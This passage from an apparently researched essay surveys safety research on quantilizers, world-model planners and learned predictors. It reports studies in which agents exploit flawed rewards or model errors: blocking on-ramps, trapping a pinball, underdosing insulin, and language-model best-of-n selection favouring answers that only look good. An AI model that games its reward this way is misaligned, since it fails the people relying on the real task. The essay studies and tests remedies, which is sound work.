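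With the check, the final plan on Wall succeeded in 76% of problems, compared with 39% without it. Stopping the original search at its best round, chosen with hindsight, gave 56%. Penalizing plans on which five predictors disagreed gave 61%. The retrained predictors in that group probably learned from the same faulty position labels, so they would tend to agree on the mistake. A version of the check that compared individual actions reached 64%.

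Across all 13 combinations, the check helped mainly where the original planner had lost many problems. MPPI, the other planner in the table, averages the candidates, giving more weight to those with a lower predicted cost. The last two columns give the success rate of a single plan, without replanning.

| World model | Task | Planner | Solved problems lost | Success without check | Success with check |
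|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM | Wall | MPPI | 68% | 0.24 | 0.55 |
| DINO-WM | Wall | Cross-entropy | 52% | 0.39 | 0.76 |
| LeWM | Reacher | Cross-entropy | 47% | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| JEPA-WM | Wall | MPPI | 32% | 0.56 | 0.94 |
| LeWM | Cube | MPPI | 17% | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| LeWM | Cube | Cross-entropy | 16% | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| JEPA-WM | Wall | Cross-entropy | 14% | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| LeWM | PushT | Cross-entropy | 8% | 0.82 | 0.81 |
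| LeWM | TwoRoom | Cross-entropy | 7% | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| LeWM | TwoRoom | MPPI | 7% | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| JEPA-WM | PushT | Cross-entropy | 6% | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| DINO-WM | PushT | Cross-entropy | 0% | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| DINO-WM | PointMaze | Cross-entropy | 0% | 1.00 | 0.92 |

In the six combinations that lost at most 8%, the check brought no significant gain, and success fell in five of them. The largest fall was from 0.67 to 0.52, on PushT, in which the agent pushes a T-shaped block into place. Tian and colleagues recommend leaving such planners unchanged. The gain was also small on Reacher, despite its high losses. Reacher's actions are forces on the joints of an arm, and their effects don't simply add up within a block of actions. A household robot arm that pushes and grips things may have the same difficulty.

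On Wall, increasing the search from 30 to 60 rounds also lowered success with the check from 0.76 to 0.65, still far above the 0.28 without it. The planner minimizes the predicted cost and the penalty together, so with more search it may eventually find plans that score well on both and still fail. Doubling the rounds did no harm on Cube, so the problem may be limited to tasks like Wall with a large systematic error.

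Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ATM*, describe a risk in training the inverse model on predicted states. A world model receives the action as an input, so its predicted states can carry information about the action in a form that real states don't. An inverse model trained on them may then recover the action almost perfectly even when the prediction is physically wrong. Tian and colleagues avoid this by training theirs on real images. But if predicted states encode actions differently than real states do, their inverse model could recover the wrong actions from good plans and so penalize those plans.

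Chen and colleagues also found, on three tasks, that planning success depended more closely on how well actions could be recovered from real state changes than on the world model's prediction error. In the RoboJEPA results, by contrast, prediction error was a good guide to planning performance, but the comparison there was mostly between models of different sizes.

### Following gradients

A planner can calculate how a small change to each action would affect the predicted result, then repeatedly adjust the whole plan to bring that result closer to the goal. This is much faster than comparing hundreds of candidate plans, but *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues, 2025) shows that it can exploit the model's errors more.

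They measured the gap between the distance to the goal in the simulator and the distance the model predicted. On 50 problems from PointMaze, a task in which the planner pushes a ball through a maze, this gap grew during gradient planning because the predicted distance fell while the distance in the simulator hardly improved. With the cross-entropy method, there was practically no gap.

Agrawal and colleagues suggest two possible reasons and tried a remedy for each. Gradient planning may steer the model into states absent from its training data, where its predictions are poor. Or the predicted distance may vary so unevenly with small changes to the actions that the planner gets stuck on actions that look good only because of the model's errors.

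For the first, they ran the planner, executed its plans in the simulator and trained the model further on the results. This didn't reduce the gap, even though the new data included the real outcomes of plans the model had predicted wrongly. The success rate of gradient planning rose from 68% to 88% on PointMaze and didn't change on Wall or PushT. They conclude that missing data isn't necessarily the cause. However, they trained for only one pass over the new data, and several rounds of planning and retraining might do better.

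For the second, they used adversarial training. For each recorded step, they looked for the small change to the state and action that most increased the model's prediction error, and trained the model to predict the recorded result despite that change. This makes the predictions vary more smoothly. The training reduced the gap, and gradient planning's success rate rose from 68% to 98% on PointMaze, from 80% to 96% on Wall, and from 42% to 76% on Reacher. The cross-entropy method with the original model succeeded on 92%, 82% and 66%, and took about ten times as long. Each figure comes from only 50 problems, so the comparison between planners is uncertain, but the improvement on PointMaze and Reacher is too large to be chance alone.

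This training also affects matching, because it teaches the model that slightly different actions have the same result, which isn't always true. A grip one millimetre to the left may miss the glass. Agrawal and colleagues report that very large changes to the state during training made planning worse, so the designer has to choose changes large enough to smooth out errors but small enough to preserve real differences.

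### Whether the cross-entropy method is safer

Agrawal and colleagues found almost no gap with the cross-entropy method, while Tian and colleagues found losses on Wall, but the two studies agree on PointMaze, the only task on which both measured the gap. Both groups used DINO-WM and the same search settings, with 300 candidates, 30 kept and 30 rounds. In Tian and colleagues' test, some round solved all 50 PointMaze problems, and so did the final plan, so no problems were lost. The method's apparent robustness may be specific to that task and that model.

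The studies report very different success rates for the same method on Wall. Agrawal and colleagues report 82% for an agent that can replan up to ten times, taking only the first step of each plan. Tian and colleagues report 39% for an agent that carries out a single plan to the end. They also test replanning under the standard procedure for Wall, which stops each search after ten rounds, before the plans get worse. The agent then succeeds 88% of the time by its second plan.

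Replanning is a useful protection that most robots would have, but it can't undo permanent harm such as a broken glass. To judge a matching procedure, we therefore need to know how often the first plan fails as well as how often the agent eventually succeeds. On Cube, the original planner's success rate was 0.64 with one plan and 0.70 with replanning, so replanning helped only a little.

### Rounds of search and the fraction q

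If the planner stopped after one round and carried out a plan chosen at random from the best 30 of its 300 candidates, it would be close to a quantilizer with q = 0.1 whose base distribution is the initial bell curve. No plan would then be more than about ten times as likely as under that curve.

The cross-entropy method instead fits a new curve to the 30 selected and repeats the selection. If the selection multiplied across rounds, two rounds would correspond to q = 0.01 and three to q = 0.001. Success on Wall peaked at 11 rounds, which would amount to about 37 bits of selection, and the full 30 rounds would amount to about 100. These figures are very rough because later rounds add less selection once the curve has narrowed.

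A limit of ten per round also doesn't strictly apply, because the planner draws its new candidates from the fitted curve, not from the 30 it kept. Suppose a plan consists of 50 numbers, two for each of 25 actions. If the curve becomes half as wide for each number, the probability density at its new centre is at least 2⁵⁰ (about a quadrillion) times the original density at that point. Even a moderate narrowing can therefore remove any useful bound.

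The planner also returns the average of the final curve, whereas a quantilizer always returns an action from its base distribution. Even with a perfect predictor, if half of the best plans go round an obstacle on the left and half on the right, their average may run into it.

The Wall results give quantilizers some support. Success kept rising for 11 rounds, which is far more selection than a 0.1-quantilizer applies, even though the model was wrong by a factor of two about how far the agent's position would change. At round 10, most of the difference in predicted cost was still real. So ranking by predicted cost with a q of 0.1 would probably have improved the plans on average.

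But rising success doesn't show that false matches are rare. Most plans in the first rounds presumably end far from the goal, and the model predicts that they will, so a filter would reject them. The safety of matching depends on how often a plan fails when the model predicts that it will reach the goal. This failure rate could be high from the start even while the overall success rate improves. Tian and colleagues executed only one plan per round for each problem, which is too few to estimate the rate. If the model predicted that every final plan on Wall would reach the goal, then 61% of those plans were false matches.

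The most direct comparison to q = 0.1 comes from *Learning Intrinsic Dynamics in Latent World Models* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which trained a model on PushT recordings shown in 24 visual styles. It compared the tenth of candidate plans that the model ranked highest with the tenth that did best when executed, as judged by the model's own measure of distance. Only 15% to 17% of the plans in one group were also in the other, when a random ranking would give about 10%. A 0.1-quantilizer that used this model would choose almost at random, so it would be nearly useless but no more dangerous than its base distribution.

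Shi and colleagues then trained the same kind of model so that actions could be recovered from consecutive states. The overlap rose to between 26% and 28%, and success with replanning rose from 9% to 77%. A planner can evidently do well even when nearly three quarters of the plans it ranks in the top tenth don't belong there, probably because many of those plans are still good enough. This somewhat supports the idea that ordinary ranking errors, as opposed to false matches, do limited damage.

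None of these studies used a quantilizer. To test one, someone could draw many plans from a fixed starting distribution, keep those whose predicted results match the goal, rank them by a separate utility function, and execute random plans from the top fraction q, for several values of q. This should require fairly few resources with the same released models and simulators. It would measure how the share of false matches changes as q shrinks, which can't be measured with a search that changes its proposal distribution every round.

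The goals would also have to come from people. In several of these tasks, the goal is a state that the agent itself reached 25 steps after the start of a recorded run, so the same body is known to be able to reach it. A robot arm may not be able to reach an outcome that a person reached. The closest test, by Agrawal and colleagues, used recordings of people's movements. The planner had to find the changes of posture that would take a person to the pose they actually reached. The plan was for a human body, so the test didn't involve reaching a person's outcome with a different body.

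Finally, these experiments count failures to reach a goal, which can be harmless, as when a simulated agent ends up on the wrong side of a wall. The reactor that exceeded its pressure limit is the only example here of a bad plan violating a safety limit, and Boney and colleagues used it as an illustration, without measuring how often such violations happened. The quantilizer's bound limits average hidden cost. To test whether it still holds under matching, an experiment would need an environment where the agent can damage things that neither the goal nor the utility function covers, and a record of how much damage people do there when they carry out the same tasks.

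## Experiments on quantilizers and on limits to departing from a trusted policy

Planners that search a learned model have no fixed limit on selection. Other researchers have tested such limits on agents whose base distribution is given. They took it from recorded human play, an existing policy's behaviour or a language model's ordinary output, without using a predictor to determine what belongs in it. If limited selection did badly even in these experiments, there would be little benefit for matching by outcome to preserve.

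### Quantilizers trained on human play

In 2019, Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks. In each, the agent's reward differed from what the designer wanted. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent, which learns by trial and error to maximize its reward, always found a way to score well while failing at the real task.

| Task | Real goal | Reward the agent received | What the reinforcement learning agent did | Human recordings |
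|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | Drive out of a valley to the finish line quickly | How far right the car is | Stayed on the right-hand hill | 901 |
| Hopper | Keep a one-legged robot upright and moving forward | Average forward lean at the ankle | Leaned forward and fell over | 3,835 |
| Video Pinball | Score points without trapping the ball | Points | Trapped the ball between two bumpers | 380 |

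To build a quantilizer, Carey sorted the human recordings by the flawed reward, kept the top fraction q, and trained a neural network on them to predict the player's action at each moment. Carey used q values of 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01, and trained a network on all the recordings to represent plain imitation.

The quantilizers beat the reinforcement learning agents on the real goal in all three tasks, but they did somewhat worse than plain imitation in Mountain Car and Video Pinball. In Hopper, the 0.01-quantilizer did substantially better than imitation, while quantilizers with larger q hardly improved on it.

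According to the theory, the best results should have been in Video Pinball, because it is the only one of the three tasks where hidden effects are never beneficial and so the only one where the safety bound applies. Carey attributes the success in Hopper to the recordings. Among human players, leaning forward was correlated with moving well, so the top recordings were better on both measures.

Small samples may explain some of the disappointing results. The top 1% of the 380 pinball games is only about four games, which is very little to train a network on, while the top 1% of the Hopper recordings is 38. In Video Pinball, lowering q didn't reliably raise the flawed score, which suggests that the networks had trouble learning to play rather than that they were exploiting the reward. The trained agents were also only approximately quantilizers. In Hopper, the agent moved each joint by the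 average of the movements to which the network assigned high probability, instead of choosing one at random.

The players controlled the same car, robot leg and flippers as the agents did, and Carey ranked the recordings by the reward they had actually earned, so there could be no errors in matching or prediction. Even so, a q below 1 clearly helped in only one of the three tasks. A designer who matches by outcome might therefore do better to choose at random among all the matched actions, since a smaller q can multiply the share of false matches and may bring little improvement.

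### When good states outnumber corrupt ones

In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues studied agents that observe the wrong reward in some states. In one example, a house robot observes the maximum reward in the shower because the water short-circuits its sensor. Their quantilizer explores until it has visited every state, picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ, and stays there.

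They prove a guarantee for this agent under three conditions. At most m of the N states are corrupt. The agent can reach any state and remain in it. Good states are plentiful, in the sense that for every δ between 0 and 1, at least a fraction 1 − δ of the states have a true reward above δ. The argument then runs as follows:

1. The agent chooses among at least (1 − δ)N states, of which at most m are corrupt. It therefore picks a corrupt one with a probability of at most m/((1 − δ)N).
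2. If it picks any other state, its true reward is at least δ. If it picks a corrupt one, its true reward may be zero.
3. Its average true reward is therefore at least δ(1 − m/((1 − δ)N)). This is highest when δ = 1 − √(m/N), where it equals (1 − √(m/N))².

If one state in a thousand is corrupt, the best threshold is about 0.97. At that threshold, at most 3.2% of the agent's choices are corrupt, and its average true reward is at least 0.94 out of 1.

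The first step uses the same calculation as the b/(pq) limit on false matches, with m/N as the share of false matches in the base and 1 − δ as q. At the robot arm's ratio of ten real matches to every false one, the best threshold is about 0.7, up to 30% of the choices can be false, and the guaranteed reward is only 0.49, so this ratio is not enough for a strong guarantee.

The third condition also matters. Only one in 10,000 of the arm's proposals clears the table, which is far too few for the theorem to apply to the proposals directly. The theorem can apply only after a filter has made good movements common enough, and the filter's mistakes then count as corrupt states.

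Everitt and colleagues illustrated the theorem on a grid of 25 tiles. Four goal tiles had a true reward of 0.9, and one corrupt tile had an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. Over 100 runs, a standard reinforcement learning agent settled on the corrupt tile and earned an average true reward of 0.009. The quantilizer earned between 0.67 and 0.77, depending on the threshold, which is about what a random choice among the four goal tiles and the corrupt tile would earn.

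With only one goal tile, the quantilizer averaged 0.38 at a threshold of 0.2, 0.13 at 0.5 and 0.05 at 0.8. Choosing evenly between the good tile and the corrupt one would have given 0.45, so the agent did worse than the simple calculation suggests, and it isn't obvious why.

Another of their examples supports choosing among outcomes rather than actions. In it, one action leads to a good state and all the others lead to a corrupt state. An agent that picks among actions with some randomness nearly always ends up in the corrupt state, because so many actions lead there. A quantilizer that picks between the two states chooses the good one half the time. Matching by outcome has the same advantage if it first draws a human outcome and then looks for an action that leads to it.

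But this agent learned which states it can reach, and what reward it will observe in each, by visiting them all. A household robot can't learn that way, because it would break all the glasses in the dining room before it had visited every state of the room.

### Choosing the best of n answers

Engineers rarely build quantilizers, but they often have a language model write n answers to a question and keep the one that gets the highest score from a reward model, a network trained to rate answers. This method has the same cap on probabilities as a quantilizer with q = 1/n, and therefore the same safety bound.

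The two methods weight answers differently. Let x be an answer's rank according to the reward model, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. Choosing the best of n answers multiplies an answer's probability by nxⁿ⁻¹, which falls gradually as x decreases from 1. A quantilizer that samples from the top 1/n multiplies the probability by n inside that fraction and by zero outside it. For large n, the best of n answers falls outside the top 1/n about 37% of the time.

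*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) works through an example in which an answer's true quality is proportional to x¹²(1 − x), where x is the answer's percentile in the reward model's ratings. True quality rises until about the 92nd percentile, then falls to zero for the highest-rated answers. If the best possible answer has a true quality of 1, a single sampled answer averages 0.19. Picking the highest-rated of n answers raises the average to a peak of 0.68 at n = 12 or 13, but it falls to 0.32 by n = 80.

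In the same example, a quantilizer would reach 0.80 with q at about 0.135, but only 0.19 with q at 1/80, which is no better than a random answer. It does better than best-of-n sampling when q is well chosen and worse when q is too small, because it picks only from the top q fraction of answers.

Khalaf and colleagues describe this rise and fall as inevitable, but their theorem is weaker. Under the theorem, quality changes direction at most once as n grows, so it could also improve steadily, decline steadily, or fall first and then rise. Even this seems too general as stated. For example, if only answers between the 50th and 90th percentiles and above the 99th are good, the chance of choosing a good answer rises to 63% at n = 3, falls to 29% at n = 25, and then climbs towards 100%.

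They also ran tests with real text. In one, they generated 60,000 summaries of a single Reddit post and reversed the ranking of the best ones. Even when they reversed only the top 5%, choosing the best of n summaries did noticeably worse, from about n = 50, than a softer version that picks at random but favours high scores. At n = 50, there is a 92% chance that at least one candidate comes from the top 5%. This is a mild test because the misranked summaries were still good, whereas a false match may be terrible.

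In a more realistic test, they treated a reward model trained on human preferences as the true measure of quality and trained much smaller reward models on its judgments. In some runs, true quality rose and then fell as n increased. In others, it fell as soon as there was more than one answer to choose from, and in a few cases it rose only at large n. The rise and fall was more pronounced when a quarter of the training labels were wrong, and when there was less training data.

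The losses at large n can be severe. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) had a small language model generate up to 512 answers to each question from three test sets, and kept the answer that a reward model scored highest. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at n = 512. It fell from 11.5% to 8.5% on the harder MATH-500, and from 17.3% to 1.7% on BigBench-Hard, which covers other kinds of reasoning. Yu and colleagues attribute the collapse on BigBench-Hard to the reward model giving higher scores to answers that only look like good ones.

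These results don't violate the bound. At n = 512, the bound limits the error rate only if fewer than one in 512 answers from the base distribution are wrong, and this model made mistakes far more often. The experiments show how bad the results can be when errors are common in the base distribution and the ranking favours them.

### Limiting actions or limiting their effects

A designer can also train an agent with a penalty for departing from a trusted policy, either in its actions or in the states it brings about. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) compares these two penalties, so it is the closest test of whether it is better to compare behaviour by its effects rather than by the actions themselves.

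In one of their tasks, a program gives insulin to simulated diabetes patients, and its flawed reward puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. The program learns to give slightly less insulin than the trusted policy would. Each dose looks normal, but the patients' glucose levels drift far outside the healthy range. A limit on actions barely penalizes this change, while a limit on states penalizes it heavily.

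Laidlaw and colleagues prove that this can happen under almost any limit on actions. In their example, the trusted policy has a small chance of leaving a good state for a bad one at each step, and the agent doubles that chance. If the chance goes from 1% to 2%, the agent's choices are still nearly the same as the trusted policy's. But of the time spent in those two states, the share spent in the good one falls from a half to about a third.

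For limits on effects, they prove a guarantee. It assumes that the flawed reward and the true one have a correlation of r over the situations and actions that occur under the trusted policy, an assumption that *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) has since taken up. If we measure gains in standard deviations under the trusted policy, then

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [gain in the flawed reward − √((1 − r²)χ²)].

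Here χ² (chi-squared) measures how far the agent's distribution of states and actions lies from the trusted one.

We can apply this to a quantilizer that makes a single decision, for which χ² is 1/q − 1. If the flawed reward follows a bell curve, the top tenth of actions averages 1.75 standard deviations above the mean. With r = 0.9 and q = 0.1, the true gain is at least 0.5 standard deviations. With r = 0.8 and the same q, the guaranteed gain is slightly below zero. With r = 0.9 and q = 0.01, it is about −1.9, so the agent could be much worse than the trusted policy. Unlike Taylor's guarantee, this one allows hidden effects to be good or bad, but it is useful only when the correlation is high.

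The experiments covered four tasks in which an agent makes many decisions. Apart from the insulin program, there were:

- *Traffic control.* A few self-driving cars try to reduce everyone's commuting time, but their reward is average speed. Without limits, they block the on-ramps so that the motorway flows freely. The trusted policy is a standard model of human driving.
- *Pandemic mitigation.* A program sets the level of lockdown in a simulated population, and its reward omits the political cost of some decisions.
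- *Tomato watering.* On a small grid, a robot gets extra reward for standing in a sprinkler, from where all the tomatoes appear to be watered.

The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, with traffic and glucose in thousands. Higher is better. All three limits use χ².

| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed reward, no limit | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
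| Trusted policy itself | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| Limit on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 6.24 |
| Limit on states | −2.18 | −10.68 | −54.7 | 9.07 |
| Limit on states and actions together | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 |

Every limit prevented the disasters that occurred without one. In the pandemic and glucose tasks, both limits that include states improved on the trusted policy, but the limit on actions didn't. A fifth task was training a language model on human preferences. The agent makes only one decision per question in that task, so limits on actions and on effects are equivalent.

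The limit on states alone is the closest to matching by outcome, because it ignores how the agent reaches each state. It beat the limit on actions in three tasks but did clearly worse in traffic control, where it barely improved on the trusted policy. A version that used KL divergence had a better median in traffic, −1.34, but a standard deviation of 22.6. With five runs, a spread that large is roughly what would result if four went well and one failed about as badly as training without any limit. Limiting states and actions together was more reliable, but a machine with a different body can't use the limit on actions, since it doesn't have the trusted policy's actions.

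These figures also somewhat overstate how well every method would perform, because Laidlaw and colleagues tried several strengths for each limit and reported the one with the highest true reward. A designer who doesn't know the true reward couldn't do this. However, Laidlaw and colleagues found that limits on effects worked over a wider range of strengths than limits on actions.

The results support comparing behaviour by its effects, but the comparison used only states that the agents had already reached in a simulator. A learned network estimated how far these states departed from the trusted ones. Laidlaw and colleagues kept retraining it on new states as the agent changed, and it only had to evaluate states after the agent had reached them. An agent that matches actions by their predicted outcomes would have to predict where an action leads before taking it, and these experiments don't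 test that step.

### A direct test of matching

None of these experiments tested a quantilizer on machine actions that a learned predictor had matched to human outcomes. A simulator would make such a test practical, because researchers could see the actual result of every action without breaking real glasses. People would clear a simulated table with a two-handed body, and the machine would have to do the same with a single gripper. The simulator would also record hidden damage, such as scratches on the table.

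The machine would use the same proposals and the same utility function in three conditions:

1. The simulator checks each proposal's real outcome, and the quantilizer chooses among the true matches.
2. A learned predictor does the matching, and the quantilizer chooses among the movements it accepts.
3. There is no matching. The quantilizer works directly on the proposals with a fraction of pq, where p is the share of proposals that the predictor accepts in the second condition.

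The predictor plays no part in the first condition, so any damage beyond that in the human recordings would come from the outcome description, the different body or the quantilizer's ranking. The difference in damage between the first two conditions would measure the harm from the predictor's errors. Comparing the second and third conditions, which limit selection equally, would show whether imperfect matching is better than none.

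Each condition would need to be run at several values of q, including q = 1, to separate the filter's contribution from the ranking's. The share of false matches grows as q shrinks only if the ranking favours them. Repeating the second condition with a separate predictor for the ranking would show how much of that growth comes from using the same predictor for filtering and ranking.

The experiment would have to be large, because the accidents that matter are rare. Each condition would need about 24,000 runs to give an 80% chance of detecting a rise from one accident per thousand runs to two, at the usual 5% significance level. With fewer runs, an experimenter could still measure the share of false matches, which is likely to be much higher than the accident rate, but could not tell whether the machine is as safe as the people it is supposed to match.

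## Remedies for prediction error and how well they have been tested

False matches can make up at most b/(pq) of a quantilizer's choices, where b is the fraction of proposals that are false matches and p is the fraction that the filter accepts. A remedy can lower b, raise p, or take the predictor out of the matching so that the formula no longer applies. A designer first needs to know how common false matches are. The most direct way to find out is to carry out some of the accepted movements and check the results.

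### Trying out a random sample of matches

If a share s of the accepted movements are false matches, the chance that n random trials find none of them is (1 − s)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−sn). This falls to 5% when sn is about 3, which is why n trials with no false matches give the 95% upper limit of about 3/n mentioned earlier. The test replaces a guess about b/p with a measured limit, but it doesn't change b or p.

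Three thousand trials without a false match put the share of false matches in the base below 0.1%. A quantilizer can multiply that share by up to 1/q, so at q = 0.01 up to 10% of its choices could still be false matches. Keeping them below 0.1% of choices requires showing that they make up less than 0.001% of the base, which takes about 300,000 trials without a false match. A household that clears the table once a day would need about eight years for 3,000 trials and about 800 years for 300,000. A thousand homes with one robot arm each could finish the larger test in 300 days, but the arms would then be in household use before the test was complete.

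Even a good predictor will often fail a test that requires 3,000 trials with no false matches. If its true share of false matches is 0.05%, half the permitted level, it has only a 22% chance of passing. A test that allows one false match needs about 4,700 trials to establish the same limit.

Testing only the movements that the quantilizer chooses takes fewer trials than testing on the base. Three thousand trials without a false match limit false matches to 0.1% of its choices. That number of trials is the same for any q, but the result holds only for the q and the utility function used in the test. If the household later decides that it cares more about speed than tidiness, the ranking of movements changes and the engineer has to repeat the test. A test on the base covers every possible ranking, and that independence from the utility function is much of the reason for using a quantilizer.

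Current practice is far from meeting either test. *WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trained robot policies inside a learned world model, then ran 30 trials per task on two real robot arms. The best result was 27 successes out of 30, and even 30 successes would only have put the failure rate below about 10%. The trials were meant to show whether the policies had improved, and 30 can be enough for that.

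Trials with real glasses can also do the harm the test is meant to prevent. If the engineer stops at the first false match, the test causes at most one false match. In the earlier example, where 9.1% of the accepted movements were false, the first would turn up after 11 trials on average. This risk is acceptable if a false match only breaks a glass, but not if it could injure somebody.

A simulator avoids the harm, but it is also a model, and Jiang and colleagues note that making simulators behave like the real world remains very hard. A simulator can still catch many of a learned predictor's mistakes. *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces WorldEcho, a test that replays actions in a simulator and compares the results with a world model's predictions. In one case, the actions failed to pick up a cup, but the world model generated a video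 of the robot lifting the cup and emptying it.

A simulator can't catch an error that it shares with the predictor. If neither represents scratches on the table, even a million simulated trials won't reveal any. Real trials with plastic glasses are a compromise, but plastic is lighter than glass and slips differently in a gripper, so success with plastic doesn't fully transfer to glass.

### Penalizing or rejecting doubtful predictions

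Another remedy is to distrust predictions that seem unreliable. Two methods from 2020, MOPO and MOReL, helped to establish this approach for agents that learn only from recorded data. Both estimate the learned model's uncertainty. MOPO subtracts a penalty from the reward in proportion to that uncertainty, while MOReL ends a simulated episode with a large penalty once the agent enters a situation where the uncertainty is too high. Both methods come with guarantees, but these hold only if the uncertainty estimate detects the model's errors.

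If a quantilizer's designer subtracts the penalty from the utility, doubtful movements rank lower but stay in the base distribution, so b/(pq) doesn't change. Rejecting doubtful movements in the filter lowers b, but it also lowers p because it discards some real matches.

Suppose the robot arm's filter accepts 1,000 real matches and 100 false ones, and a detector then rejects 90% of the false ones and 10% of the real ones. The false share falls from 9.1% to 1.1%, and at q = 0.1 the maximum share of the quantilizer's choices that can be false matches falls from 91% to 11%. The detector would have to reject 99 of the 100 false matches to reduce the false share to about 0.1%.

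Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HaWMPO*, a separate group from the one behind WorldEcho, trained such a detector for a world model that generates video. They had the model predict what would follow recorded actions, compared the predictions with the recordings, and scored each short clip on appearance, depth, motion and image quality. The detector learned to estimate this score from the predicted clip and the actions, without seeing the recording. During training in the world model, the reward for each clip is then

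adjusted reward = (1 − αH) × original reward,

where H is the detector's estimate of how unreliable the clip is, from 0 to 1, and α sets the strength of the penalty.

On three groups of simulated tasks from the LIBERO benchmark, the average success rate was 48.7% before any training in the world model, 60.9% after training without the detector, and 63.7% after training with it. Most of the detector's gain came from one group, where it raised success from 69.2% to 77.2%. On the Goal tasks, success fell from 64.0% to 61.6% with the penalty set at α = 0.3 but rose to 66.2% at α = 1. The right penalty therefore depends on the task, and a designer who can't measure real success won't know which value to choose. On a real robot, the policy trained with the detector succeeded in 32 of 40 trials, compared with 27 for the original policy and 29 for the best competing method. Differences this small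 could easily be due to chance.

A penalty of this form is too weak for matching. At α = 0.3, a clip rated completely unreliable by the detector keeps 70% of its reward, so a falsely predicted success still ranks far above a correctly predicted failure. That may be acceptable in training, where a policy learns from many clips and some of the bad ones still contain useful information. A filter for a quantilizer would need to reject any movement whose unreliability score exceeds a threshold.

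Chen and colleagues also tested the detector on 50 clips that people had labelled, 18 of them as false. It scored a randomly chosen false clip higher than a faithful one about 94% of the time, with a plausible range of 86% to 99%. Scoring by image quality alone did so 31% of the time, worse than guessing, so the false clips tended, if anything, to look better. The detector's result is encouraging, but 18 false clips are too few to show whether it misses one false match in a hundred. The test also didn't use clips that a search had picked because they looked successful. Tian and colleagues tested standard methods for spotting unusual inputs on plans that a search had picked, and found that they did little better than guessing.

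A model's confident errors are the hardest to catch. Predictors trained on different samples of the same data disagree where the data leave room for different guesses, but they agree where the data are wrong, as they probably did on the Wall task. HaWMPO's detector doesn't depend on disagreement, so it can learn to recognize a confident error if similar errors occur in its training clips, but nothing in its training teaches it to recognize new kinds. Because it learns only from video, it also can't learn to flag a hairline crack that is invisible in the video.

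Inferring actions from predicted states is a more specialized check of the same type, and it worked well on Wall. Adversarial training tries to remove the errors instead of flagging them.

### Retraining on the selected actions

A predictor trained on human demonstrations is prone to false matches. Most demonstrations succeed, so the predictor learns that actions usually succeed. *VLAW* (2026), which presents a method for improving a robot's policy and its world model in turn, identifies this over-optimism as one of the two main problems with learned world models. Success is also a normal outcome of human actions, so an over-optimistic predictor matches bad movements to human ones by default.

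The obvious correction is to carry out the movements most likely to be selected, record what happens, and train the predictor on the results. This lowers b for the movements the agent would choose, where it matters most. Jiang and colleagues do this once, halfway through training. They train a world model on 1,500 recordings of the original policy, improve the policy inside the model, collect 1,000 recordings of the improved policy, retrain the model on them, and continue.

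They also ran a useful comparison. With only the first 1,500 recordings, the final policy succeeded on 75.8% of tasks, averaged over two groups of LIBERO tasks. Another 1,000 recordings of the original policy raised this to 77.5%, but 1,000 recordings of the improved policy raised it to 82.5%. The amount of data was the same in both cases, so most of the gain came from recording the behaviour that training had selected. Before the retraining, success inside the model kept rising while real success lagged behind, and afterwards the two moved closer together. (In this comparison, "real" means the benchmark's simulator, which is much more accurate than the learned model.)

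Agrawal and colleagues found that retraining didn't narrow the gap between prediction and reality. But their planner follows gradients and may find new errors as fast as one round of retraining removes old ones. A quantilizer selects much less strongly, so it is probably closer to the case Jiang and colleagues studied.

One round may not be enough, and there is no general reason to expect repeated rounds to converge. Jiang and colleagues say that they have no formal account of how the model's errors affect the policy, and no bound on how far the policy falls short of the best one. The evidence on repeated rounds is mixed:

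- *Language models.* *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) simulates a process that alternates between training a language model against a reward model and retraining the reward model on new judgments. Exploitation of the reward model shrank from round to round, but the improvement began to level off after three rounds, and the paper concludes that it can't be eliminated completely.
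- *A robot task that got worse.* When the WorldEcho group reproduced *VLAW* on a simulated task with one particular world model and policy, success fell from 59% to 46% after one round and to 14% after two.
- *Robot tasks that got better.* The same group then added filters for unreliable clips and used a world model trained on a broader range of actions. On a different simulated task, success rose from 52% to 65% over two rounds. On a real robot that stacks cups, it rose from 48% to 68%, with 25 trials at each stage.

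The group attributed the collapse to the policy learning from imagined attempts that only appeared to succeed. Some clips showed progress only because an arm was distorted or a gripper had vanished, and others looked fine but didn't follow the actions. Of the 3,000 imagined attempts in each round, the new filters kept only 553 in the first round and 365 in the second.

A quantilizer's designer can avoid part of this problem by leaving the proposal distribution fixed and training the predictor only on real outcomes, so that false successes never become training data for later proposals. If every correction held and caused no new errors, b could only fall, but correcting one of a neural network's predictions changes others. Progress also slows as false matches become rare. When 9.1% of accepted movements are false, an engineer finds about nine false matches in 100 trials, but at 0.1% it takes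 about 1,000 trials to find one.

The trials used for retraining can't also serve as the safety test, because they tested the old predictor. After the last round of retraining, the engineer has to draw a new sample, and only the trials in that sample count toward n in the 3/n limit.

A designer can also collect varied data before any selection takes place. Chen and colleagues trained six world models on successful demonstrations and tested them on 1,750 action sequences, including altered demonstrations and movements drawn from the robot's full range. All six were less accurate on the unfamiliar actions than on the demonstrated ones. Training on a similarly broad range of actions reduced the average error in the robot's predicted motion by 21% to 47%. This helps, but it is far short of the hundredfold reduction in false acceptances that the table-clearing example needed.

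### Letting a person use the machine's controls

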